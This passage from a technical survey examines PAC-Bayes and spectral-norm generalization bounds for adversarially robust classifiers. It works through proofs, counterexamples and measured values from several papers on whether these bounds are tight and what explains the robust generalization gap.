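| Sandal versus ankle boot | 0.086 | 0.227 | 0.103 |
| 4 versus 9 | 0.111 | 0.360 | 0.148 |
| Coat versus shirt | 0.306 | 0.768 | 0.389 |

The reported bounds already include the factor of 2, since the Theorem 6 bound for 4 versus 9 without any defence is 1.059 and inverting kl never gives a number above 1. The 0.065 bound for 1 versus 7 is therefore twice an upper bound of about 0.033 on the average tree's error. The measured risks are smaller than the reported bounds by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5, and the doubling accounts for a good part of that gap.

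Training against the attack improves both the vote and its guarantee. On 1 versus 7, a vote trained without a defence had an averaged risk of 0.263 and a bound of 0.577. Training on uniform noise reduced these to 0.151 and 0.355, still well above the 0.021 and 0.065 in the table. However, the bound contributes little to the robustness itself. A vote trained with ordinary PGD, without the second step, had an error of 0.027 under PGD, practically the same as the 0.028 of the vote with a certificate.

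The undefended vote's error under ordinary PGD was 0.245, below its averaged risk of 0.263. An averaged risk can't exceed the worst case, so PGD must have missed some vulnerable images, even though, unlike the noisy perturbations, it was aimed at the learned vote. However, the noise can push a perturbation slightly outside the ball, typically to a length of about 1.01.

The disagreement penalty can make the averaged-max bound much looser. On 1 versus 7, with noisy PGD in training and testing, the bound for real-valued voters was 0.136 with a separate attack on each tree and 1.389 with the disagreement penalty. Dividing out the factor of 2 implies a penalty of at least 0.63. On the other five tasks, the penalised bound for real-valued voters ranged from 1.118 to 2.354, so it was vacuous on all of them. For sign voters on 1 versus 7, the two versions were close, at 0.137 and 0.143. But the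 penalised bound can be vacuous even with sign voters, as it was for 4 versus 9 without a defence, at 1.718.

### From the average back to the worst case

Viallard and colleagues observe that the errors under ordinary attacks stayed below their bounds, and conclude that the bounds also give non-vacuous guarantees on the classical robust risk. The errors did stay below the bounds in every row of the table above, but not in all of their results. On 4 versus 9, after training on uniform noise, the averaged risk under noisy IFGSM was 0.128 and the Theorem 6 bound was 0.316, but the same vote had a test error of 0.442 under ordinary IFGSM. With no defence, the bound was 0.387 and the error under ordinary IFGSM was 0.447. These results are consistent with the theorem, because it limits only the averaged risk, which was below the bound. But 0.316 was too low as a ceiling on the robust error, by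 at least 12 percentage points.

Their Proposition 4 offers a correction that would make the step legitimate. Let $\Delta$ be the distribution of examples after a random perturbation from $\omega$, and let $\Pi$ be their distribution after the worst perturbation in the ball. The vote errs on some set of inputs and labels. This set has probability $A_1(H_Q)$ under $\Delta$ and $R(H_Q)$ under $\Pi$, and the two probabilities can differ by at most the total-variation distance, so

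$$R(H_Q) \le A_1(H_Q) + \mathrm{TV}(\Pi\|\Delta).$$

Mustafa and colleagues object that this distance is very hard to estimate in practice, and that the method therefore gives no guarantee on the adversarial risk over the population. The objection seems right, and computing time is not the only difficulty. To sample from $\Pi$ we need the worst perturbation of each image, but if we had it, we could evaluate the robust loss directly and wouldn't need a correction. The distance may also be too large to help. Suppose the images that $D$ can produce lie so far apart that their balls don't overlap. For each image, $\Pi$ then puts all its weight on one point, while continuous noise gives every single point probability zero. The total variation is therefore 1, and the inequality holds for any classifier.

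The bound is still a valid and fairly tight ceiling on the error under one specified way of perturbing inputs. This is useful if the perturbations really do arise that way, as sensor noise might, and $\omega$ is chosen to match. The factor of 2 also holds in the worst case. If we can bound the robust error of the individual voters, twice that bound is a ceiling on the vote's error when an adversary attacks the vote itself. This requires an empirical robust error that is certain not to be too low, which certificates from randomised smoothing can supply.

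## From a random network to one trained network

The PAC-Bayes inequality bounds the average error of networks drawn from a posterior $Q$, not the error of a single trained network. The standard solution is to add Gaussian noise to the trained network's weights, but only in the proof. If a little noise barely changes the outputs, the trained network and its noisy copies predict the same class on every example except those where the top two class scores are nearly equal, and a bound for the copies gives a bound for the trained network.

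From here on, $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$, and $f_w(x)[j]$ is its score for class $j$. The symbol $u$ is noise in the weights, not a change to the input, and $h$ is now the width, the largest number of units in any layer.

### The bridge for ordinary error

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) gave the version of this argument that later work builds on. It counts an example as an error unless the correct class's score leads the best other score by more than $\gamma$. Let $L_\gamma(w)$ be the probability of such an error on an example from $D$, and let $\hat L_\gamma(w)$ be the fraction of such errors in the training sample. $L_0(w)$ is then the ordinary error, with ties counted as errors.

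Fix a prior $P$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over samples, the following holds for all weights $w$ and all noise distributions at once. If

$$\Pr_u\Big[\max_{x,\,j}\big|f_{w+u}(x)[j]-f_w(x)[j]\big|<\frac{\gamma}{4}\Big]\ge\frac12,$$

then

$$L_0(w)\le\hat L_\gamma(w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\|P)+\ln\frac{6m}{\delta}}{m-1}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(w+u\|P)$ is the divergence from $P$ of the distribution of $w+u$, with $w$ held fixed. The maximum in the condition runs over every possible input, not just the training images.

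The proof keeps only the noise draws that move every score by less than $\gamma/4$. Let $\tilde Q$ be the distribution of the resulting networks. For any network $\tilde w$ in $\tilde Q$, the lead of one class over another has moved by less than $\gamma/2$. Wherever $f_w$ errs, the correct class has no lead, so in $f_{\tilde w}$ it leads by less than $\gamma/2$. Hence $L_0(w)\le L_{\gamma/2}(\tilde w)$. The same reasoning on the training sample gives $\hat L_{\gamma/2}(\tilde w)\le\hat L_\gamma(w)$. The PAC-Bayes inequality for $\tilde Q$, applied to the margin loss at $\gamma/2$, connects the averages of $L_{\gamma/2}(\tilde w)$ and $\hat L_{\gamma/2}(\tilde w)$ over $\tilde Q$.

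Discarding draws can increase the divergence from $P$, because $\tilde Q$ is more concentrated than $Q$. The divergence of $Q$ is a weighted average of the divergences of the kept part and the discarded part, minus an entropy of at most $\ln 2$. The discarded part's divergence can't be negative and the kept part has weight at least one half, so $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q\|P)\le 2(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+1)$. The factor of 2 comes from the "one half" in the condition. A smaller fraction would also work, but it would give a larger bound.

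In the earlier example with 60,000 training examples, a KL term of 5,000 and an empirical error of 0.10, the kl form bounded the random classifier's error by 0.26. Doubling the KL term gives a bound of about 0.35 for the fixed network, if the empirical error is still 0.10 when we require a lead of $\gamma$. With the lemma's printed constants, the penalty alone is 1.16, so the bound is vacuous.

### How much noise a network tolerates

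The lemma applies to any predictor. To use it for a neural network, we need to know how far weight noise can move the outputs. Take a network of $d$ layers with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_d$ and ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers by zero. Write $\|W\|$ for the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and $\|W\|_F$ for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose that every input has Euclidean length at most $B$, and that the noise $U_i$ in each layer satisfies $\|U_i\|\le\|W_i\|/d$. Then

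$$|f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)|\le eB\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|\Big)\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|U_i\|}{\|W_i\|}.$$

The proof follows the discrepancy through the layers. Let $\Delta_i$ be the distance between the noisy and the noiseless network's outputs after layer $i$. A ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so

$$\Delta_{i+1}\le\big(\|W_{i+1}\|+\|U_{i+1}\|\big)\Delta_i+\|U_{i+1}\|\,|x|\prod_{j\le i}\|W_j\|.$$

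The first term is the discrepancy from earlier layers, which the next layer multiplies by at most $(1+1/d)\|W_{i+1}\|$. The second is the discrepancy that the next layer's noise adds. Over $d$ layers, the product of the $1+1/d$ factors is less than $e$.

We can now choose the noise level. Doubling one layer's weights and halving another's leaves a ReLU network's outputs unchanged, so we may assume that every layer has the same spectral norm $\beta$. Give every weight independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. With probability at least one half, the noise matrices in all the layers have spectral norm at most $\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)}$. The outputs then move by less than $\gamma/4$ if $\sigma$ is a small enough constant times

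$$\frac{\gamma}{dB\beta^{d-1}\sqrt{h\ln(dh)}}.$$

With a Gaussian prior centred at zero and the same $\sigma$, the KL term is $|w|^2/2\sigma^2$. Substituting $\sigma$ gives a constant times $B^2d^2h\ln(dh)/\gamma^2$, multiplied by $\beta^{2d-2}\sum_i\|W_i\|_F^2$. This last factor is the spectral complexity,

$$\Phi(w)=\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|^2\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|^2}.$$

One obstacle remains. The prior needs the same $\sigma$, which depends on $\beta$ and so on the trained weights, whereas $P$ must not depend on the sample. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore prepare a grid of values for $\beta$ in advance, prove the bound for each, and use the grid point nearest to the trained network. The grid can be short because extreme values need no proof. If $\beta^d<\gamma/2B$, the scores are too small for any class to lead by $\gamma$, so $\hat L_\gamma(w)=1$. If $\beta^d>\gamma\sqrt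 m/2B$, the penalty exceeds 1. About $dm^{1/2d}$ values cover the range between, which for 19 layers and 50,000 examples means a grid of 25 and adds roughly 3 to the numerator. The result is

$$L_0(w)\le\hat L_\gamma(w)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2d^2h\ln(dh)\,\Phi(w)+\ln\frac{dm}{\delta}}{\gamma^2m}}\right).$$

### Moving the weights moves the attack

To bound the robust error in the same way, it seems natural to compare the two networks on attacked inputs. Let $a_w(x)$ be the perturbation that an adversary picks against $f_w$ at $x$. The condition would then concern the difference

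$$f_{w+u}\big(x+a_{w+u}(x)\big)-f_w\big(x+a_w(x)\big).$$

Without an adversary, both networks receive the same $x$, and only the weights differ. Here the inputs differ too. Adding and subtracting $f_w(x+a_{w+u}(x))$ splits the difference into two parts:

$$\big[f_{w+u}(x+a_{w+u})-f_w(x+a_{w+u})\big]+\big[f_w(x+a_{w+u})-f_w(x+a_w)\big].$$

The first bracket compares two networks at the same input, so the layer-by-layer bound applies with $B+\varepsilon$ in place of $B$. The second compares one network at two inputs, which can be $2\varepsilon$ apart no matter how small the noise is.

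A one-dimensional example shows how badly this can go wrong. Let the clean input be 0 and the radius 1. At a perturbed input $x'$, let the correct class score $3+2x'$ and the only other class score $1.9+2x'+|x'|$. The correct class leads by $1.1-|x'|$, so $x'=1$ and $x'=-1$ are equally good for the adversary. If the slope of the correct score changes from 1.999 to 2.001, the worst input jumps from 1 to $-1$, and both scores at the worst input fall by about 4. The condition would then require $\gamma$ to be above 16, although the correct class never leads by more than about 1.1 and its smallest lead inside the ball is 0.099 for both slopes.

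### The gradient assumption of 2018

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, bounded the second bracket by assuming enough regularity to keep the attack from jumping. Their simplest case is the fast gradient method (FGM), an attack that takes one step of length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient of the loss. If $g$ is that gradient, the perturbation is $\varepsilon g/|g|$. When the weights change, $g$ becomes some $g'$, and the direction of the step turns by at most

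$$\left|\frac{g}{|g|}-\frac{g'}{|g'|}\right|\le\frac{|g-g'|}{\sqrt{|g|\,|g'|}}.$$

Adding a small vector to a very short gradient can reverse its direction, so the proof assumes that the gradient's length is at least some $\kappa>0$ for every network in the class, every label and every input within $\varepsilon$ of the possible data. The gradient must also vary smoothly with the weights, which rules out ReLU but allows smooth activations such as tanh. Without ReLU, we can't rebalance the layers, so the proof instead assumes that all the spectral norms lie within a constant factor of their geometric mean.

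The theorem has the same form as the one for ordinary error, with $B+\varepsilon$ in place of $B$, a somewhat larger logarithmic term, and $\Phi$ multiplied by $(1+C)^2$, where

$$C=\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|\Big)\sum_{i=1}^d\prod_{j=1}^i\|W_j\|.$$

(Xiao and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on spectral bounds, restate this factor without the square.) The penalty grows with the square root of $\Phi$, so it increases by a factor of about $1+C$. For five layers of spectral norm 1 and $\varepsilon=0.5$, that factor is 26 at $\kappa=0.1$ and 251 at $\kappa=0.01$, and it goes to infinity as $\kappa$ goes to zero. If the spectral norms are 2 instead, the factor at $\kappa=0.1$ is close to 10,000.

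Farnia and colleagues report that their experiments on standard image tasks support the assumption. But checking sampled images can't establish it for every input near the data, and training makes it harder to satisfy. With cross-entropy, the loss gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident of the right label. For two classes, the gradient is proportional to the probability assigned to the wrong one, so assigning the right label a probability of 0.999 scales the gradient by 0.001. $\kappa$ therefore has to be smaller when the network fits the data better.

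The extra term is larger for attacks with several steps, because each step can amplify the disagreement left by the one before. The bound for such an attack contains a geometric series with one term per step. In the five-layer example with $\kappa=0.1$, a ten-step attack with step size 0.1 brings the extra term to more than five billion. A third theorem covers an adversary who faces a quadratic penalty on the size of the perturbation instead of a hard limit. It requires the gradient to change slowly enough that the adversary's problem is concave and has a single solution.

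### Comparing robust margins

Xiao and colleagues leave the jumping outputs alone, and suspect that no general bound on them exists. They compare the smallest lead inside the ball, which hardly moved in the example above. For two classes $i$ and $j$, define the robust margin

$$RM_w(x;i,j)=\min_{|x'-x|\le\varepsilon}\big(f_w(x')[i]-f_w(x')[j]\big).$$

This is a single number, and the lemma needed here holds for any real-valued function $g_w(x)$. Suppose that changing the weights from $w$ to $w'$ changes the function's value by at most $A|x|$ at every $x$, where $A$ depends on the two sets of weights but not on $x$. Then the function's minimum over the ball changes by at most $A(|x|+\varepsilon)$.

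For the proof, let $x_1$ minimise $g_w$ over the ball and let $x_2$ minimise $g_{w'}$. Since $x_1$ is the best choice against $w$, switching to $x_2$ can only raise $g_w$. Therefore

$$g_w(x_1)-g_{w'}(x_2)\le g_w(x_2)-g_{w'}(x_2)\le A|x_2|\le A(|x|+\varepsilon).$$

Exchanging the roles of $w$ and $w'$ gives the same bound in the other direction, which completes the proof. Each comparison evaluates both networks at the same input, so the proof doesn't use the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$. It only needs the ordinary weight-perturbation bound at points of the ball, which have length at most $|x|+\varepsilon$.

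The one-dimensional linear classifier $g_w(x)=wx$ makes this concrete. Suppose that the correct label is positive, so $wx$ is the margin. Changing $w$ to $w'$ changes it by exactly $|w-w'|\,|x|$, which means $A=|w-w'|$. The adversary moves $x$ against the sign of $w$, and the robust margin is

$$\min_{|x'-x|\le\varepsilon}wx'=wx-\varepsilon|w|.$$

The difference between $|w|$ and $|w'|$ is at most $|w-w'|$, so the robust margin changes by at most $|w-w'|(|x|+\varepsilon)$, as the lemma requires. Take $x=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$:

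| Change of weight | Worst input | Robust margin | Actual change | Lemma's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.1 | stays at 1.5 | 1.5 to 1.65 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| $-1$ to $-1.1$ | stays at 2.5 | $-2.5$ to $-2.75$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 to $-0.01$ | jumps from 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.015 to $-0.025$ | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The second row reaches the limit, so we can't replace $|x|+\varepsilon$ with anything smaller in general. In the third row, the worst input moves across the whole ball while the robust margin changes by 0.04. The 2018 assumption also fails in this row. The gradient of the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-wx})$ with respect to $x$ has length about 0.005 at both weights, and it is zero at $w=0$, which lies between them.

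### Assembling the robust theorem

For a ReLU network, the lead of one class over another changes by at most twice the change in the outputs. The layer-by-layer bound and the lemma therefore give

$$|RM_{w+u}(x;i,j)-RM_w(x;i,j)|\le 2e(B+\varepsilon)\Big(\prod_{l=1}^d\|W_l\|\Big)\sum_{l=1}^d\frac{\|U_l\|}{\|W_l\|}.$$

The step from noisy copies to the fixed network must also use robust margins. Let $R_\gamma(w)$ be the probability that, somewhere in the ball, the correct class leads by $\gamma$ or less, and let $\hat R_\gamma(w)$ be the fraction of training examples for which this is true. Then $R_0(w)$ is the robust error. The smallest lead over all rivals and all points of the ball equals the smallest of the robust margins $RM_w(x;y,j)$ over $j\ne y$, because the two minima can be taken in either order. If noise moves each of these margins by less than $\gamma/2$, the smallest also moves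 by less than $\gamma/2$, and the proof for ordinary error used only this fact. As before, discarding the bad draws gives $R_0(w)\le R_{\gamma/2}(\tilde w)$ and $\hat R_{\gamma/2}(\tilde w)\le\hat R_\gamma(w)$, and doubles the KL term.

The condition now allows a change of $\gamma/2$ instead of $\gamma/4$, which cancels the factor of 2 from comparing leads. The old formula for $\sigma$ therefore still works once $B+\varepsilon$ replaces $B$, and so does the grid. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $w$,

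$$R_0(w)\le\hat R_\gamma(w)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2d^2h\ln(dh)\,\Phi(w)+\ln\frac{dm}{\delta}}{\gamma^2m}}\right).$$

This theorem covers the exact robust error of a fixed ReLU network, whereas the 2018 theorems cover specific attacks. Unlike those theorems, it needs no assumption about gradients. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ recovers the theorem for ordinary error.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the extra terms in earlier robust bounds were mathematical artefacts, and that the large robust gap probably comes from the larger $\Phi$ of adversarially trained networks. The first conclusion follows from the theorem, which gives a valid bound without those terms. The second is a conjecture, because we can't infer what causes the gap from an upper bound that lies far above it, as this one does on real networks.

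### Other perturbations and architectures

The layer-by-layer bound uses the Euclidean norm of the inputs, so other norms require a conversion. If $B$ and $\varepsilon$ refer to the $\ell_p$ norm of inputs with $n$ coordinates, the theorem holds with $B+\varepsilon$ multiplied by $\max\{1,n^{1/2-1/p}\}$. For the maximum norm, this factor is $\sqrt n$, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

The lemma's proof works for any set of permitted inputs, not just a ball, as long as the set is the same for both networks, so that each network's minimiser is also a permitted choice against the other. Xiao and colleagues therefore allow any such set $C(x)$ and replace $B+\varepsilon$ with $D$, the largest Euclidean length of any permitted input (here $D$ does not denote the data distribution). For example, an adversary who may rotate a square image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees only rearranges its pixels. This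 leaves the length unchanged, so the penalty for a given network is the same as with no adversary.

In a residual network, each layer adds its input to its output, so a layer can stretch a vector by up to $\|W_i\|+1$. The same induction then yields a weight-perturbation bound with $\|W_i\|+1$ in place of $\|W_i\|$, and the stated theorem has the complexity

$$\Phi_{\mathrm{res}}(w)=\prod_{i=1}^d(\|W_i\|+1)^2\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{(\|W_i\|+1)^2}.$$

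The published proof omits the steps between the weight-perturbation bound and the theorem, and one of them needs more work. Rebalancing the layers changes a residual network's outputs, because the added input doesn't scale with the weights, so we can no longer assume equal spectral norms. Using a separate noise level for each layer, proportional to $\|W_i\|+1$, gives the same $\Phi_{\mathrm{res}}$. The prior then needs a grid for every layer, which makes the logarithmic term roughly $d$ times larger, but this increase is small compared with the complexity term.

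### Attempts to remove the width

The factor $h\ln(dh)$ comes from giving every weight the same noise and then controlling the spectral norm of the whole noise matrix. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, turn the choice of noise into an optimisation problem. They look for a sensitivity matrix $A$ such that no output changes by more than $|Au|$, and give the noise a covariance $\sigma^2\Sigma$ that may differ between directions. Keeping $|Au|$ below $\gamma/4$ with probability one half fixes $\sigma$. Minimising an upper bound on the KL term then gives

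$$\Sigma=\Big(I+\frac{16c\,|w|^2}{\gamma^2}A^\top A\Big)^{-1},\qquad c=1+2\ln2+\sqrt{4\ln2}\approx4.05.$$

Directions that strongly affect the outputs get less noise. Since $|Au|$ is the length of a vector, the proof no longer has to bound the spectral norm of a random matrix, and the logarithm of depth and width disappears.

The factor that replaces $h\ln(dh)$ depends on $A$. The table lists the possible factors, where $K$ is the number of classes. The numbers are for ten layers of width 1,000 and ten classes.

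| Choice of noise analysis | Factor | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of the noise (Neyshabur and colleagues) | $h\ln(dh)$ | 9,210 |
| Diagonal $A$ | $h^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| Low-rank $A$ | $K$ | 10 |

The diagonal version builds on the layer-by-layer bound above and is worse for wide networks. The low-rank version would shrink the penalty by a factor of about 30. It relies on the fact that the output of a network with $K$ outputs depends, to first order, on only $K$ directions in each layer's weights, so noise in the other directions doesn't change the output to first order. For convolutional networks, which apply one small filter at many positions, Yi and colleagues also replace the norms of the full weight matrices with norms of the filters. If a layer applies its filter at 1,024 positions, the squared Frobenius norm of the full matrix is 1,024 times the squared length of the filter,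 so the reduction could be large.

However, the low-rank proof has two gaps. It replaces the change in the outputs with its first-order approximation and drops the remainder. In a two-layer network with one weight of 1 in each layer and an input of 1, raising both weights by 0.1 changes the output from 1 to 1.21. The change of 0.21 exceeds $|Au|$, which is 0.20, so the inequality the proof relies on is false here.

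The other gap would remain even if the approximation were exact. The $K$ sensitive directions depend on the input, but the condition requires one noise distribution to work for all inputs. For example, a single linear layer might have 784 inputs, 10 outputs and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each weight. Among inputs of length 1, the noise moves the outputs by about $\sqrt{10}\,\sigma\approx3.2\sigma$ for a fixed input and about $(\sqrt{784}+\sqrt{10})\sigma\approx31\sigma$ for the worst input. Covering all inputs therefore requires noise about ten times smaller, which makes the KL term about a hundred times larger. The proof for convolutional layers with wrap-around padding also has a gap, because it treats the Fourier transform as if it commuted with the ReLU.

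Yi and colleagues prove their theorems for ordinary error and name the adversarial case as an extension. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* extends the low-rank version to that case. It studies networks that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. At every layer, each node combines its own features with its neighbours' outputs from the previous layer, and the network computes the final scores from an average over the nodes. The adversary may change each node's feature vector by up to $\varepsilon$ and rewire the edges arbitrarily.

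The proof handles robustness by exchanging minimisers again, with $B$ now limiting the length of each node's feature vector. Letting the adversary rewire the graph freely adds nothing to the penalty, because the matrix that passes messages between neighbours has spectral norm at most 1 for any set of edges. But it can greatly raise the empirical robust error. If the label depends on the edges, an adversary allowed to replace all of them can make most graphs look like members of another class.

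The stated bound improves on earlier ones by replacing the factor of $h\ln(dh)$ in an earlier robust bound with $K$, and by removing a dependence on the reciprocal of the smallest spectral norm in the network. With that dependence, one layer of norm 0.01 could raise the bound's scale parameter to at least 100. For graph convolutional networks, a simpler special case, the quantity under the square root becomes $(B+\varepsilon)^2d^2K\Phi(w)$ plus a logarithmic term, all divided by $\gamma^2m$.

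Both gaps in the low-rank argument recur here. The proof treats the first-order expansion as an exact equality, and the sensitive directions depend on the input. The second gap is harder to avoid under attack. For ordinary error, a condition that holds for each fixed input with high probability over the noise might be enough. But the lemma on minima compares the networks at $x_1$ and $x_2$, and at least one of these points depends on the noise draw. A guarantee for each fixed input doesn't cover a point that the adversary picks after seeing the noise, so $h\ln(dh)$ remains the safer factor for robust error.

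## What the spectral bound depends on and how large it is

For a fixed ReLU network, the penalty in the theorem of Xiao and colleagues is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2d^2h\ln(dh)\,\Phi(w)+\ln\frac{dm}{\delta}}{\gamma^2m}}.$$

On real networks, the first term under the root is so large that we can ignore the logarithm $\ln(dm/\delta)$ and look at the other factors.

### The factors one at a time

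The example is a network with ten layers of width 1,000, trained on CIFAR-10, and an adversary who may change each colour value by up to 8/255. The last column gives the multiplier on the penalty when one factor doubles and the others stay the same.

| Factor | What sets it | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Input size $B$ | Data | 1.97 |
| Sample size $m$ | Data | 0.71 |
| Perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ | Threat | 1.03 |
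| Depth $d$ | Model, before training | 2.07 |
| Width $h$ | Model, before training | 1.47 |
| Spectral complexity $\Phi$ | Model, through training | 1.41 |
| Margin $\gamma$ | User of the bound, within what the trained model allows | 0.50 |

The radius has little effect on the penalty. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, so its Euclidean length is at most $\sqrt{3072}\approx55.4$. The adversary can add at most 1.74 to that, which raises the penalty by 3%. If the attacked image's colour values must also stay between 0 and 1, its length is still at most 55.4, and the version of the theorem for general perturbation sets gives the same penalty as without an adversary.

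Doubling $\gamma$ halves the penalty, but it also raises the empirical robust error, which the table leaves out. The error rises because more training examples fail to keep a lead of $\gamma$ throughout the ball. The theorem holds for a $\gamma$ fixed in advance, but a user can try several values by splitting $\delta$ among them, as Viallard and colleagues did with their candidate priors. This loosens the bound only slightly.

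Comparing $\Phi$ between two networks means little unless we also compare their margins. Doubling the weights in the last layer doubles every score, and therefore every lead, without changing any prediction. It also makes $\Phi$ four times as large, so $\sqrt\Phi/\gamma$ stays the same if $\gamma$ doubles with the leads. A network with a large $\Phi$ may therefore just have large scores.

### Computing $\Phi$

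Yi and colleagues interpret the two parts of $\Phi$ as follows. The first is the square of the product of the spectral norms, and this product limits how much the network can stretch the difference between two inputs. The second is a sum over layers that describes how each matrix spreads its stretching over directions. A layer contributes 1 if its matrix stretches only one direction, and $r$ if it stretches $r$ directions equally.

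Consider a network with three layers of two units each, whose weight matrices are diagonal.

| Diagonal entries | Squared spectral norm | Squared Frobenius norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 9 | 10 | 1.11 |

The product of the squared spectral norms is 36 and the ratios add up to 4.36, so $\Phi=157$.

Multiplying every matrix by 1.1 raises every spectral norm by 10%. The ratios don't change, but the product grows by a factor of $1.1^6$, which raises $\Phi$ to 278. The penalty contains the square root of $\Phi$, so it grows by a factor of $1.1^3\approx1.33$ if the margin stays the same. With $d$ layers the factor is $1.1^d$, which is 2.6 for ten layers, 6.1 for nineteen and 117 for fifty. The figure of 2.07 for doubling the depth therefore applies only if the extra layers leave $\Phi$ unchanged, which they usually won't.

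The constants in the proof matter too. Xiao and colleagues' choice of noise makes the KL term about

$$\frac{882\,(B+\varepsilon)^2d^2h\ln(4dh)\,\Phi(w)}{\gamma^2}$$

when the prior's grid point matches the network exactly. For the small network, suppose that attacked inputs have length at most 1, and take $\gamma=1$. The proof then allows noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 on each weight, and the KL term is about 7.9 million. With 50,000 examples the penalty is 50. It would take about 127 million examples to bring the penalty down to 1, for a network with twelve weights, six of which are zero.

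### Measured values on VGG-19

Xiao and colleagues evaluated the ordinary bound on normally trained VGG-19 networks and the robust bound on adversarially trained ones. The last row uses the gaps they measured on the same networks.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bound | $1.33\times10^4$ | $1.34\times10^9$ | $3.41\times10^{11}$ |
| Robust bound | $3.23\times10^4$ | $5.97\times10^{10}$ | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |
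| Robust bound divided by ordinary bound | 2.4 | 45 | 49 |
| Robust gap divided by ordinary gap | 8.6 | 5.6 | 3.3 |

All six bounds are vacuous because they exceed 1, the highest possible error rate. Xiao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their result and note that norm-based bounds for ordinary error share it. They list no value for the 2018 bound of Farnia and colleagues.

How much data would fix this? The penalty shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. If the weights and margins stayed the same, bringing the CIFAR-10 value below 1 would take

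$$50{,}000\times(5.97\times10^{10})^2\approx1.8\times10^{26}$$

examples. Someone collecting a billion images per second would need over five billion years. The weights would not really stay the same, since a network trained on more images would end up with different norms. So the number is a measure of how loose the bound is and not a forecast of how much data robust learning needs.

Smaller weights would reduce the value faster. Over 19 layers, dividing every spectral norm by 3.7 would bring it down to 1 if the margins didn't shrink, but they normally would. Better mathematics for the width factor would not be enough on its own, since even a thousandfold improvement would leave the CIFAR-10 value at 60 million.

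### Does $\Phi$ explain the robust gap?

Xiao and colleagues draw an explanation from their theorem, which we can set out in four steps.

1. The robust gap after adversarial training is much larger than the ordinary gap after ordinary training.
2. The bounds on the two gaps have the same form, and the one new quantity, $\varepsilon$, has little effect.
3. Adversarially trained networks have a larger $\Phi$ relative to their margins.
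4. So the larger $\Phi$ probably accounts for the larger gap.

The first step is an observation, the second follows from the theorem, and the table supports the third. With a radius of 8/255, $\varepsilon$ accounts for a factor of only 1.03 out of the 45 on CIFAR-10. The architecture and sample size are the same in both rows, so the remaining factor of 43 must come from $\sqrt\Phi/\gamma$. Raising every spectral norm by only 22% would produce that factor in a 19-layer network. Part of it may also come from the margin, since a network's smallest margin inside the ball can't be larger than its margin at the centre, and Xiao and colleagues list smaller robust margins as a possible contributor.

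The fourth step is the weak one, because a factor in an upper bound can change without the gap changing. In 2018 a reader could have blamed the large robust gap on the extra factor in the bound of Farnia and colleagues, but that factor later turned out to be unnecessary. If someone proves a bound with a smaller quantity in place of $\Phi$, the same objection will apply to blaming the gap on $\Phi$.

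The measurements are also inconclusive. From MNIST to CIFAR-100, the ratio of the bounds rises from 2.4 to 49 while the ratio of the gaps falls from 8.6 to 3.3. However, the differences between the gaps are 8.5, 42 and 55 points, which rise along with the bounds. Comparing bounds across datasets can also be very misleading. The robust gap on MNIST and the ordinary gap on CIFAR-10 are almost equal, at 9.67 and 9.21 points, but the bound for the second is about 40,000 times larger.

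Three datasets and one architecture are very little evidence, and task difficulty is an obvious common cause. Xiao and colleagues note that spectral complexity grows with the difficulty of the task. A harder task may require larger weights to fit the training set and also leave a larger gap on new data, without the weights causing the gap. Comparing many networks trained on the same data would be more informative.

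### Norms, margins and sharpness across many networks

Kim, Park and colleagues made that comparison in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023). They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255, combining three residual architectures with ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training. They also varied the number of attack steps, the optimiser, the batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. The robust gaps ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points.

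For each measure, they computed Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation. It is the share of network pairs in which the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap, minus the share in which it doesn't. A $\tau$ of 0.79 means that the measure and the gap rank about 90% of pairs the same way, and a $\tau$ of zero means that the measure predicts which network has the larger gap no better than a coin toss.

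| Measure on the training set | All networks | Same architecture | Networks with a good fit under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Distance from initial weights | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Average margin on attacked images | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Inverse squared margin on attacked images | 0.35 | 0.34 | −0.01 |
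| Sharpness | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.26 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.63 |

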